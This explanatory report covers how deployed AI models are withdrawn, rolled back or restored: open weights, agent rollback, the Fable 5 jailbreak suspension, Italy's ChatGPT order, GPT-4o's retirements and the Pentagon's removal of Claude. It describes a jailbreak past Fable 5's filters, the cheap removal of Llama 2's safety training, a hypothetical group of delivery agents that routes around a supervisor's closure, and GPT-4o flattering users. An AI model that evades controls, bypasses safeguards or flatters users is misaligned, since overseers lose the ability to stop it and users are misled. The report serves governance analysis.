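Operators that run a published model on their own computers can roll back most easily, because no supplier can retire the old version. Yu and colleagues could still test Llama 2 in 2026, three years after Meta released it. For the same reason, publishing a model is nearly irreversible for its developer.

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved. Within about a week someone posted them on a public file-sharing network, and Meta's takedown requests did not stop the weights from spreading. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but other users put copies back.

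People also build new models from published ones by training them further on their own data, compressing them to fit on a laptop, or merging them with other models. The original developer often doesn't know who has the resulting models. If the developer later finds a dangerous flaw, a corrected version protects only the people who choose to download it. Safety training is a weak defence, because anyone with the weights can remove it with further training. Simon Lermen and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed it from the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200.

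After publishing a model's weights, the developer can still stop offering them, warn users and publish a fix. Hosting sites can delete the copies they find, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model for customers. Courts and regulators can pursue a business that uses it. In the EU's terms, the developer can still withdraw the model from further supply but can hardly recall it. These measures may be enough if the harm comes from ordinary businesses using a flawed model, since most of them will switch when they hear of the problem. The measures do little to stop someone who has a copy and wants to cause harm. A developer can keep control of the model for longer by offering it as a hosted service first and publishing the weights only after some months of experience.

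### Systems that act and remember

An AI agent carries out tasks with tools such as email, databases and payment systems, so its mistakes can affect more than the conversation. Suppose a housing office uses an agent to arrange repairs. Over a weekend, a faulty update causes it to cancel 400 bookings, write to the tenants and wrongly record in its memory that a contractor has gone out of business. On Monday the office restores the earlier model. The bookings are still cancelled, and some tenants have made other arrangements. The restored model also reads the false record and does not book the contractor.

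The office could restore Friday's backup of its database, but that would erase the changes staff made over the weekend. If the office has a log of everything the agent did, it could reverse the agent's changes one by one. It can't unsend the letters, so it would have to write to the recipients again. The office can limit such damage beforehand by holding outgoing messages for an hour and requiring a person to approve irreversible steps. It can also label each entry in the agent's memory with its date and source, so that staff can find and delete the bad ones.

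If a system keeps learning from new data, its weights may change as well. *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a chapter of a training text on AI and personal data, warns that correcting a model with small updates can make it lose abilities. Retraining from scratch is cleaner but can cost far more. An operator could return to the weights it saved before the bad data arrived, but the model would lose everything it has learned since.

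### The closed delivery region

Stopping one activity without shutting down the whole group of agents is harder still if the agents learn to work around obstacles. *From Emergence to Reversibility* (Han and Boyle, 2026) proposes a research agenda on this problem and illustrates it with an imaginary delivery business run by agents. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles, and repair agents keep communications working. At first every delivery needs a fresh route, so a human supervisor can close a region by withholding its routes while deliveries continue elsewhere.

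The agents then become more efficient as checkers save verified routes for reuse and repair agents learn to restore broken links. The next time the supervisor closes the region, a checker passes a saved route over a repaired link to a dispatcher, and vehicles keep entering. No agent has exceeded its permissions. The supervisor can still withhold routes, but doing so no longer keeps vehicles out, and this could not be seen in the delivery figures before the closure.

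In this example, Han and Boyle propose a gate at the last step that lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its region. Checkers may keep their saved routes. The supervisor has to install and test the gate before the old control fails, a step the paper calls a control handoff.

The paper states the general aim as two conditions. An intervention J by the supervisor is good enough if:

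Risk(J) ≤ ε and Service(J) ≥ u

A growing system stays reversible, in the paper's sense, if the supervisor always has at least one authorised intervention that keeps risk at or below a maximum acceptable level, ε, and service at or above a minimum acceptable level, u. Risk is the worst-case probability that the forbidden effect still occurs over a set period, allowing for how the agents might adapt. Service is the useful work that continues.

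Suppose the business accepts a risk of 1 per cent and wants to keep 90 per cent of its other deliveries. With invented figures, its options might look like this:

| Intervention | Risk before the agents learn | Risk afterwards | Other deliveries that continue | Good enough afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 40% | 95% | No |
| Authorisation gate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 92% | Yes |
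| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% | No |

A control may also work even when the supervisor lacks good grounds to rely on it. If the records don't show that a dispatcher delegated its authority to another agent, nobody can be sure that every vehicle passes through the gate. Han and Boyle want a written record for each control that lists what it blocks, the assumptions it depends on, and the events that require a new test. They also suggest separating the right to stop from the right to restart. A limited emergency stop would take effect at once and be reviewed later, while restarting would need new evidence and independent approval.

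Nobody has yet tested these ideas on a working system. The gate is easy to add once the supervisor knows about the bypass, but according to the paper, the hard part is knowing in advance. Estimating a worst case over every way that agents might adapt may be impossible outside small models. The agenda also uses "reversible" narrowly, to mean that a supervisor can prevent an effect from now on. Preventing it does nothing about the vehicles that have already driven into the region.

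### AI debris

Frimpong uses the term "AI debris" for what persists in an organisation after it withdraws a system, and sorts it into six kinds. Each has a question that an auditor could ask:

| What may remain | Question for the organisation |
|---|---|
| Harm to particular people | Is anyone still suffering from the system's past decisions? |
| Tainted records | Do current files contain classifications that the system produced? |
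| Old routines | Does the procedure still assume that the system's outputs exist? |
| Lost skills | Could staff do the task competently today without the system? |
| Responsibility that nobody owns | Can the organisation name the person who must put things right? |
| Distrust | Do people whom the system never affected still doubt the organisation? |

Records tainted by a withdrawn system are easy to overlook. If a fraud model marks a claimant as high risk and the agency later drops the model, the mark may stay on the file. A caseworker may then treat it as a fact, and the agency may do the same if it uses those files to train its next model.

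The evidence for the lasting effects is uneven. Amazon developed a recruiting tool between 2014 and 2017 that marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The company abandoned it, but no independent account shows whether it changed how recruiters judged applicants afterwards, and Frimpong admits that any claim that it did is an inference. The Dutch childcare benefit scandal is far better documented. The cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, and the debts and disruption contributed to more than 1,600 cases in which child protection services removed children from their homes. But the algorithm did not cause all of this damage, much of which came from the tax authority's harsh rules for recovering money.

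Frimpong proposes a withdrawal protocol in which the organisation preserves the system's outputs and decision logs, searches its files for contamination, keeps a route open for appeals, and names an officer responsible for the remaining risk. Organisations would have to produce the evidence most likely to be used against them, which the Post Office tried to avoid doing in 2010. Frimpong therefore expects few to volunteer, and proposes that large buyers and regulators require the protocol in contracts and licences, with legal protection for honest reports like that in aviation.

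A public agency should normally be responsible for the decisions it made with the system, since its duties to claimants don't end with the supplier's contract. It may need the supplier's logs to work out what happened. If the contract gives it no right to those logs after termination, the agency may be responsible for errors it can't trace.

Under privacy law, organisations should not keep personal data longer than they need it. According to the chapter on decommissioning, they should look for such data in training sets, logs, backups and the model's weights, which may have memorised details about individuals. The chapter allows for longer storage where the law requires it. But deleting everything immediately could destroy evidence that victims need. Some patients never had their kidney waiting time corrected because their old laboratory results were missing. A sensible compromise is to keep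 a restricted set of records for appeals and compensation, with a fixed date for deleting it.

The chapter also advises organisations to trace every connection to a system before switching it off. If a bank retires its fraud detector but leaves another service connected to it, for example, customers might keep getting false alarms.

### Data centres and long contracts

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to a count by Tom's Hardware (2026) after their first-quarter results. That was 77 per cent more than in 2025, and much of the money pays for data centres and their chips. Contracts for the electricity and computing behind AI can also last many years. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner will restart. In November 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy $38 billion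 of computing from Amazon over seven years.

Such spending creates pressure against ending AI use, but little against replacing one system with another. The owner of a half-empty data centre has much more to fear from customers who give up AI altogether than from customers who change models. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about 14 months, so a 20-year power contract could outlast 17 such models. Anthropic says that it retires models to make room for new ones, so while computers are scarce, the investment helps to push old models out.

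A model that engineers have tuned for Google's chips, however, may need considerable work before it runs well on Nvidia's. A customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount with one cloud company may find that that company doesn't offer the model the customer wants. The customer owes the minimum whether or not it changes models, so the payment is no reason to keep the present one. A benefits agency that pays for each request has no data centre to fill, so the pressure to fill one affects it only indirectly, through its suppliers' prices and sales efforts.

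An agency's dependence on one system comes mostly from its own software, approvals and staff. In Kim's data, moving to another model took a median of 6 added lines of code for an application that only sent prompts, 63 for one with agents or tools, and 693 for one built on a fine-tuned model, which the customer had trained further on its own data. Fine-tuning makes an agency particularly dependent because, under OpenAI's rules, a fine-tuned model shuts down when its base model does, and the customer has to start again.

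Only 8 per cent of the migrations that named a new model went to a different provider, and customers whose applications had broken were no more likely to leave. Those who stayed may have been locked in, or they may have liked the supplier's next model. A count of lines of code also leaves out most of what switching involves in a regulated setting. A hospital replacing an AI device needs another device with its own clearance, and its staff must learn to use it.

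Lost skills are harder to classify. They make a hospital dependent on its present system if no other system can do the work. If several can, the hospital is dependent on automation in general, much as it is with the data centres, and its managers could change suppliers and still be unable to return the work to people.

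## Frontier models suspended, rolled back or restored

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all customers on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing them. The US government had just restricted who could use the models. Both were available again by early July. Journalists and lawyers have reconstructed the episode in unusual detail, but much of their information comes from Anthropic.

### Three days on the market

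Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The model is very good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them, which helps both people who repair systems and people who attack them. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the less restricted version, only to organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. It released Fable 5 to the public with filters that send risky requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead.

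Officials already doubted Anthropic's control over who could use its Mythos models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

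Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's filters, known as a jailbreak. Events moved quickly from there (times are US Eastern):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to a source at Anthropic |
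| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department restricting foreigners' access |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Anthropic has cut off all users |
| 26 June | The department lets a list of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. The company's source said officials gave no details of the threat, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to the company said the government had known about the planned release and had not objected. But an official told Axios that the administration had already spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, said Anthropic's chief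 executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. On either account, Anthropic had less than a day between the government's first demand and the order.

### An export rule used to switch off a model

The government used a tool that it normally applies to sales of goods such as computer chips. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains how it works:

1. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), can write privately to one company to say that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation.
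2. Under export law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
3. The June letter required a licence before any foreign person could have access to either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out.
4. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well.

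Commerce has often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive*" calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

Lawyers disagree about whether the rule covers chatting with a model. Fable 5's users receive its answers but never see its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review essay notes that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce might reply that a foreign laboratory could copy much of a model's ability by training another model on a large number of its answers. The essay doubts that this argument would be enough, because people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program, and BIS does not treat giving a foreigner the compiled program as a deemed export. The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence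 uses in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter's restrictions applied to foreigners from every country.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. Writing before the letter became public, he found the government's authority plausible, since an answer explaining how to carry out a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. But he noted that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, because existing rules had not traditionally covered it.

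Legion LegalTech, a legal-technology company, asked a federal court on 23 June to strike down the order, as The Next Web (2026) reports. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which gave the company most of what it wanted. Continuing the case would have been difficult because Congress exempted export controls from the usual procedure for challenging agency decisions. The company would mostly have had to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

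### What the jailbreak revealed

Anthropic itself had called the hacking skills of its Mythos models too dangerous for general release, and officials feared that a hostile state could gain access to them through Fable 5. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, the government was concerned that these abilities would reach "people who shouldn't have them". The letter didn't explain the danger, but in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

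Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that evening, says the technique had exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in the company's tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of them, which the first statement had not mentioned. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

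Outside experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who has advised on international export rules, read a report on the bypass. She said the researchers had used a manual, multi-step process to get scripts for testing software repairs, which is everyday defensive work, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. They said other models could reproduce the results. This support is useful, but Moussouris got the report from Anthropic, and many of the signatories wanted such models for their own work.

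Even if weaker models can do everything the researchers showed, that does not fully address the government's concern. Anthropic measured what the researchers had obtained, but a security official would also worry about what a more determined attacker might obtain next. The filters are the main barrier between the public and Mythos 5's abilities, so the discovery of a flaw in them within days of release is some evidence that there may be others.

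Anthropic replied that it had deliberately set the filters to block a lot of harmless work, so someone who gets past this outer margin is still a long way from the dangerous abilities. It added that thousands of hours of testing before the launch had not produced a "universal" jailbreak that unlocks those abilities broadly. This is a good reason not to treat every bypass as an emergency. It remains uncertain whether variations on Amazon's technique could have gone further. Anthropic says the technique gave access to nothing unique to Mythos, but outsiders mostly have to take its word for that.

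### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, to recognise Amazon's technique. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. These claims, including the researchers' findings, all come from Anthropic.

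A block rate of 99 per cent is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would work is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The real chance may be much lower, because similar attempts tend to fail in the same way and Anthropic monitors for misuse. More importantly, the figure covers only one technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one.

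The new classifier also flags more honest requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic gave no figure for these false alarms, but they can easily outnumber the attacks. Suppose users send a million coding requests a day, 100 of which use the forbidden technique, and the classifier wrongly flags one honest request in 200. It would stop 99 of the 100 attacks and send about 5,000 honest requests to the weaker model.

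Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards;
- to report significant jailbreaks quickly and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

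It is not clear which of these changes the government required. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that US officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns. Herrera and Nolan cite reports that officials at first insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass, which many experts think are impossible. Fable 5 came back with a filter for one known technique, so the government either settled for less or decided the risk was smaller than it had feared. The 737 MAX returned to service under published conditions that an inspector could check on each aircraft, but nobody outside the talks could make a similar check on Fable 5.

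The partial return on 26 June suggests that the original order could have been narrower. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the letter allowing the return exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence rule. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were on the list. Mythos 5 was available only by invitation, so Anthropic already knew which organisations had it. If the first letter had contained the same exemptions, the listed organisations need not have lost access. Exempting users of Fable 5 would have been harder, because anyone could sign up for it. Reddie adds that shutting off everyone may also have served a political purpose for Anthropic.

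### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the dispute showed the need for an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. It proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has four parts:

| Part | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools can already do the same | The jailbreak significantly speeds up even an expert |
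| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | Instructions are already online |

The grades in Anthropic's version run from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found, has since published a draft that scores each part from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that capability gain counts most because it limits how far the other scores can move the result. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then.

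If Anthropic is right about what weaker models can do, Amazon's jailbreak would get a low score for capability gain and therefore a low grade. It might be rated more serious on discoverability, since researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model within days, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). With a shared scale, the government and Anthropic would at least have seen which part they disagreed about.

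The scale compares each jailbreak with whatever tools are available at the time, so as those tools improve, the same jailbreak gets a lower grade even though it can do as much damage as before. This is reasonable for measuring how much one jailbreak adds, but if several companies each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, no single jailbreak may ever get a high score. Regulators face a similar problem with medical AI if each update only has to come close to the previous version.

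A grade also does not determine what happens to the model. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to take the model offline. The scale would trigger a review only if developers and governments agreed in advance that a certain grade requires reconsidering the release. They would also have to decide who assigns the grade, since a developer has an interest in a low one.

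### The objections to the procedure

Many of the order's critics wanted more regulation of AI. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent process set out in law. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, made a similar point and asked whether hostility to the company had influenced the decision. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and did not restrict OpenAI's comparable security product. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and said the law did not require them to.

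The government had a reasonable argument for acting quickly. If a dangerous jailbreak is spreading, attackers can use it during months of consultation. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that none of this would have happened if it had paused access or fixed the problem. The argument for speed supports a short emergency suspension, but it does not explain why Anthropic and the public got so few reasons afterwards. Japan Today reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, said a functioning administration would have asked for more tests or safeguards before the release.

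At the administration's request, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the process in a June executive order. Under that process, which is supposed to be voluntary, developers can let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before release.

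### Italy's order on ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It said that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, appeared to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the day after the order.

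In April the Garante published its conditions for lifting the order, most of which OpenAI had to meet by the end of the month. OpenAI had to:

- publish a clear notice about how it uses personal data;
- base its training on consent or legitimate interest, and not on its contract with users;
- let people object to the use of their data, including people who had never used ChatGPT;
- let people have false information about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible;
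- ask Italian users their age, and introduce a stronger check by the end of September;
- run a public information campaign.

ChatGPT returned on 28 April with new notices, forms and an age question. The Garante had mostly won changes to the service around the model. The model could still generate false claims about people, and OpenAI said it could delete false information but not yet correct it.

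The legal dispute outlasted the suspension. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for its earlier conduct. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. By then Italians had been using ChatGPT again for almost three years, so the case could affect only the fine.

The order gave researchers a rare chance to measure how losing access to a model affects people's work. In a first analysis, the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers roughly halved for two working days and then recovered, and that more people used tools to get around the block. Their later study of over 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Both studies cover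 a few weeks in 2023, before many firms had built ChatGPT into their work.

### Three decisions about GPT-4o

OpenAI has reconsidered its deployment of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, several times without being ordered to. An update fully released on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users and agree with them even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day. The restoration took about a day.

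OpenAI's review found that some of its expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the launch. The company released the update anyway because its automated tests and user trials looked good. None of these measured flattery, and users in the trials may even have favoured it, because people often like to hear that they are right. OpenAI said it would treat such behaviour as grounds to block future launches, even when other results were good.

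On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the old model and others because they had become attached to its personality. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days. OpenAI could restore the model quickly because it was still running it for developers who used its programming interface.

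OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. That was still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure understates demand because free users could not choose the model. Users campaigned again, but this time OpenAI did not change its mind. There was also a safety argument for removal, since families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicides. OpenAI denied responsibility.

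### A model paused inside OpenAI

A company can use a model for its own research and software before any customer has access to it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its use of such an internal model and then resumed it with monitoring. An outside regulator might also have allowed use to continue under an added condition, but here the company that built and used the model also decided when to pause it and when it was safe to continue. Outsiders usually learn of an internal pause only if the company tells them, whereas customers notice when a public model is withdrawn. Outsiders also cannot check whether anyone reads the monitoring results or could stop the model because of them.

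### What a handful of cases can support

| Decision | Who reopened it | Trigger | Time to act | Conditions for return | Route of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended, June 2026 | US Commerce Department | Amazon's jailbreak report | About a day | Not published | Talks, a licence application or a federal lawsuit |
| ChatGPT restricted in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | A data leak and privacy concerns | 10 days after the leak | Published, with deadlines | Italian courts |
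| GPT-4o update rolled back, April 2025 | OpenAI | Flattering answers and users' complaints | About three days | None; the earlier version returned | Complaints to OpenAI |
| GPT-4o restored, August 2025 | OpenAI | Users' protests | One day to promise its return | A paid subscription | Complaints to OpenAI |
| GPT-4o retired, February 2026 | OpenAI | Low use, by its own account | About two weeks' notice | None offered | Complaints to OpenAI, which failed |
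| Internal OpenAI model paused, disclosed July 2026 | OpenAI | Concerns that led to monitoring | Unclear | Monitoring | None for outsiders |

These cases disprove the claim that a model cannot be removed once millions of people use it. Like the collections of cancelled public systems, they cannot show how often faulty systems stay in use. The sample is also narrow, since three of the rows concern one model and four concern decisions by one company.

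These cases also do not show that a suspension prevented harm. If no attacker used Fable 5 during the 18 days of controls, the order may have worked, or there may have been no serious threat. It is just as hard to tell why the government let the model return, because the new classifier, Anthropic's commitments, the open letter, the lawsuit and pressure from American businesses all came within the same few weeks.

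These decisions were also quick largely because conditions were favourable. Anthropic's customers, for example, could go back to Opus 4.8, which they had been using a few days earlier. None of these cases involved an order against a model with published weights or an operator with no fallback.

The cases are more useful for comparing procedures. The Garante published its reasons and conditions, so outsiders could compare its demands with OpenAI's changes. The Commerce Department acted faster but left no comparable record. Another developer whose model is jailbroken cannot learn from the Fable 5 case what would get the model suspended or what the developer would have to do to restore it.

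## Removing an embedded model: Claude in the Pentagon

In February 2026 the government ordered the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to stop using Anthropic's Claude models. The department had used them since 2024, and its staff and contractors had built software and working habits around them. By contrast, customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 had been using it for three days. In October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, so its exit can be compared with what people predicted in March. Much of the evidence comes from unnamed sources.

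### How Claude became part of the work

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the early history, most of which neither side disputed. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

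Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified networks. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that Claude worked more like a chatbot than an agent. It ran on top of existing software, turned large amounts of raw information into readable intelligence, and had no connection to weapons.

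A chatbot that only answers questions is fairly easy to replace, but Pentagon staff also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write software and automate tasks. Maven, a Palantir platform that supports intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. Two unnamed sources described this to Reuters in a March report that Air Force Times carried. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software as well as change the model.

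### Two limits on use

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both had been in its terms with the Pentagon from the beginning.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible when they wrote existing law. The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

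On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that might compromise national security systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused despite these threats, which conflicted because one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other that the military could not do without it.

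| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for those such as the Pentagon; Hegseth bans military contractors from any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws |
| 5 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove its products within 180 days |
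| 26 March | A California court blocks the president's order, Hegseth's ban and one designation |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The California court gives judgment for Anthropic |
| 1 September | The 180 days end |
| 25 September | The Washington court upholds the other designation |
| October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

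The California court's March order did not keep Claude in the Pentagon. The second designation stayed in force, and the order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers anyway.

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude much faster. The Office of Personnel Management blocked it on the day of the president's order, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, the health department told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which would have been the first step in a planned exit. The speed of these cut-offs doesn't show how much work they disrupted.

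### What people expected in March

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the magazine reported that it would take minutes. But a replacement for Claude would also need strict security reviews before it could run on a classified system, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months". An unnamed contractor told Reuters that recertifying systems could take months. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said recertification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one.

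Developers also stood to lose the agents they had made for sifting through data. Users had learned through trial and error which of Claude's answers needed a second look, and they would have to do the same with a new model. Kahn, who studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, worried that people would keep checking for Claude's usual mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

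A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still building workflows with it. The chief information officer of another federal agency planned to do the same, betting on a deal before the deadline. This was a reasonable bet at the time. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". Anyone who rebuilt a system for OpenAI's models straight away risked having to rebuild it again for Claude.

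### How long it took

Within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. The agreement did not immediately produce a working replacement for Claude. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

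On 10 September, nine days after the 180 days had run out, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, that the Maven work had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven's users already had newer versions of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, but it isn't clear when the Pentagon approved each model for classified use.

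Michael is a named official with direct knowledge, but he led the failed negotiations and had an interest in showing that the Pentagon could manage without Claude. His word alone is weak evidence of exactly when Maven stopped using Claude.

In October a Pentagon spokesperson told MeriTalk that the department "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Michael gave a narrower answer on television on 20 November. Asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said it was not using it for "war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His answer does not rule out other uses, although he may have been speaking loosely.

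| Task | Expected in March | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the model | Minutes | No separate figure |
| Recertify the systems | Months, or 12 to 18 months | Replacements in use on Maven by September, according to Michael |
| Rebuild parts of Maven | A major undertaking | Maven's work moved months before September, according to Michael |
| Remove Claude everywhere | 180 days | About 90 per cent of classified work moved after 189 days; use ended by October, according to the Pentagon |
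| Retrain users | Much longer than the swap | No measurement |

If the October statement is accurate, the Pentagon took about seven months, slightly longer than it had allowed and much less than Saunders had suggested. He may have overestimated how long reviews take. Reviewers may also have rushed because the secretary wanted Claude removed, or a new model inside an approved platform may have needed less checking than a new system. These explanations have different implications for safety, and the public evidence doesn't show which is correct.

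The date Claude stopped running also doesn't show when the work recovered. An official told Reuters in March that staff were already doing some of Claude's tasks by hand, such as searching large datasets with Microsoft Excel. An agency can meet a removal deadline by going without a replacement for a while. Measuring the full disruption would require comparing how long the same tasks took and how many errors people made before and after the removal.

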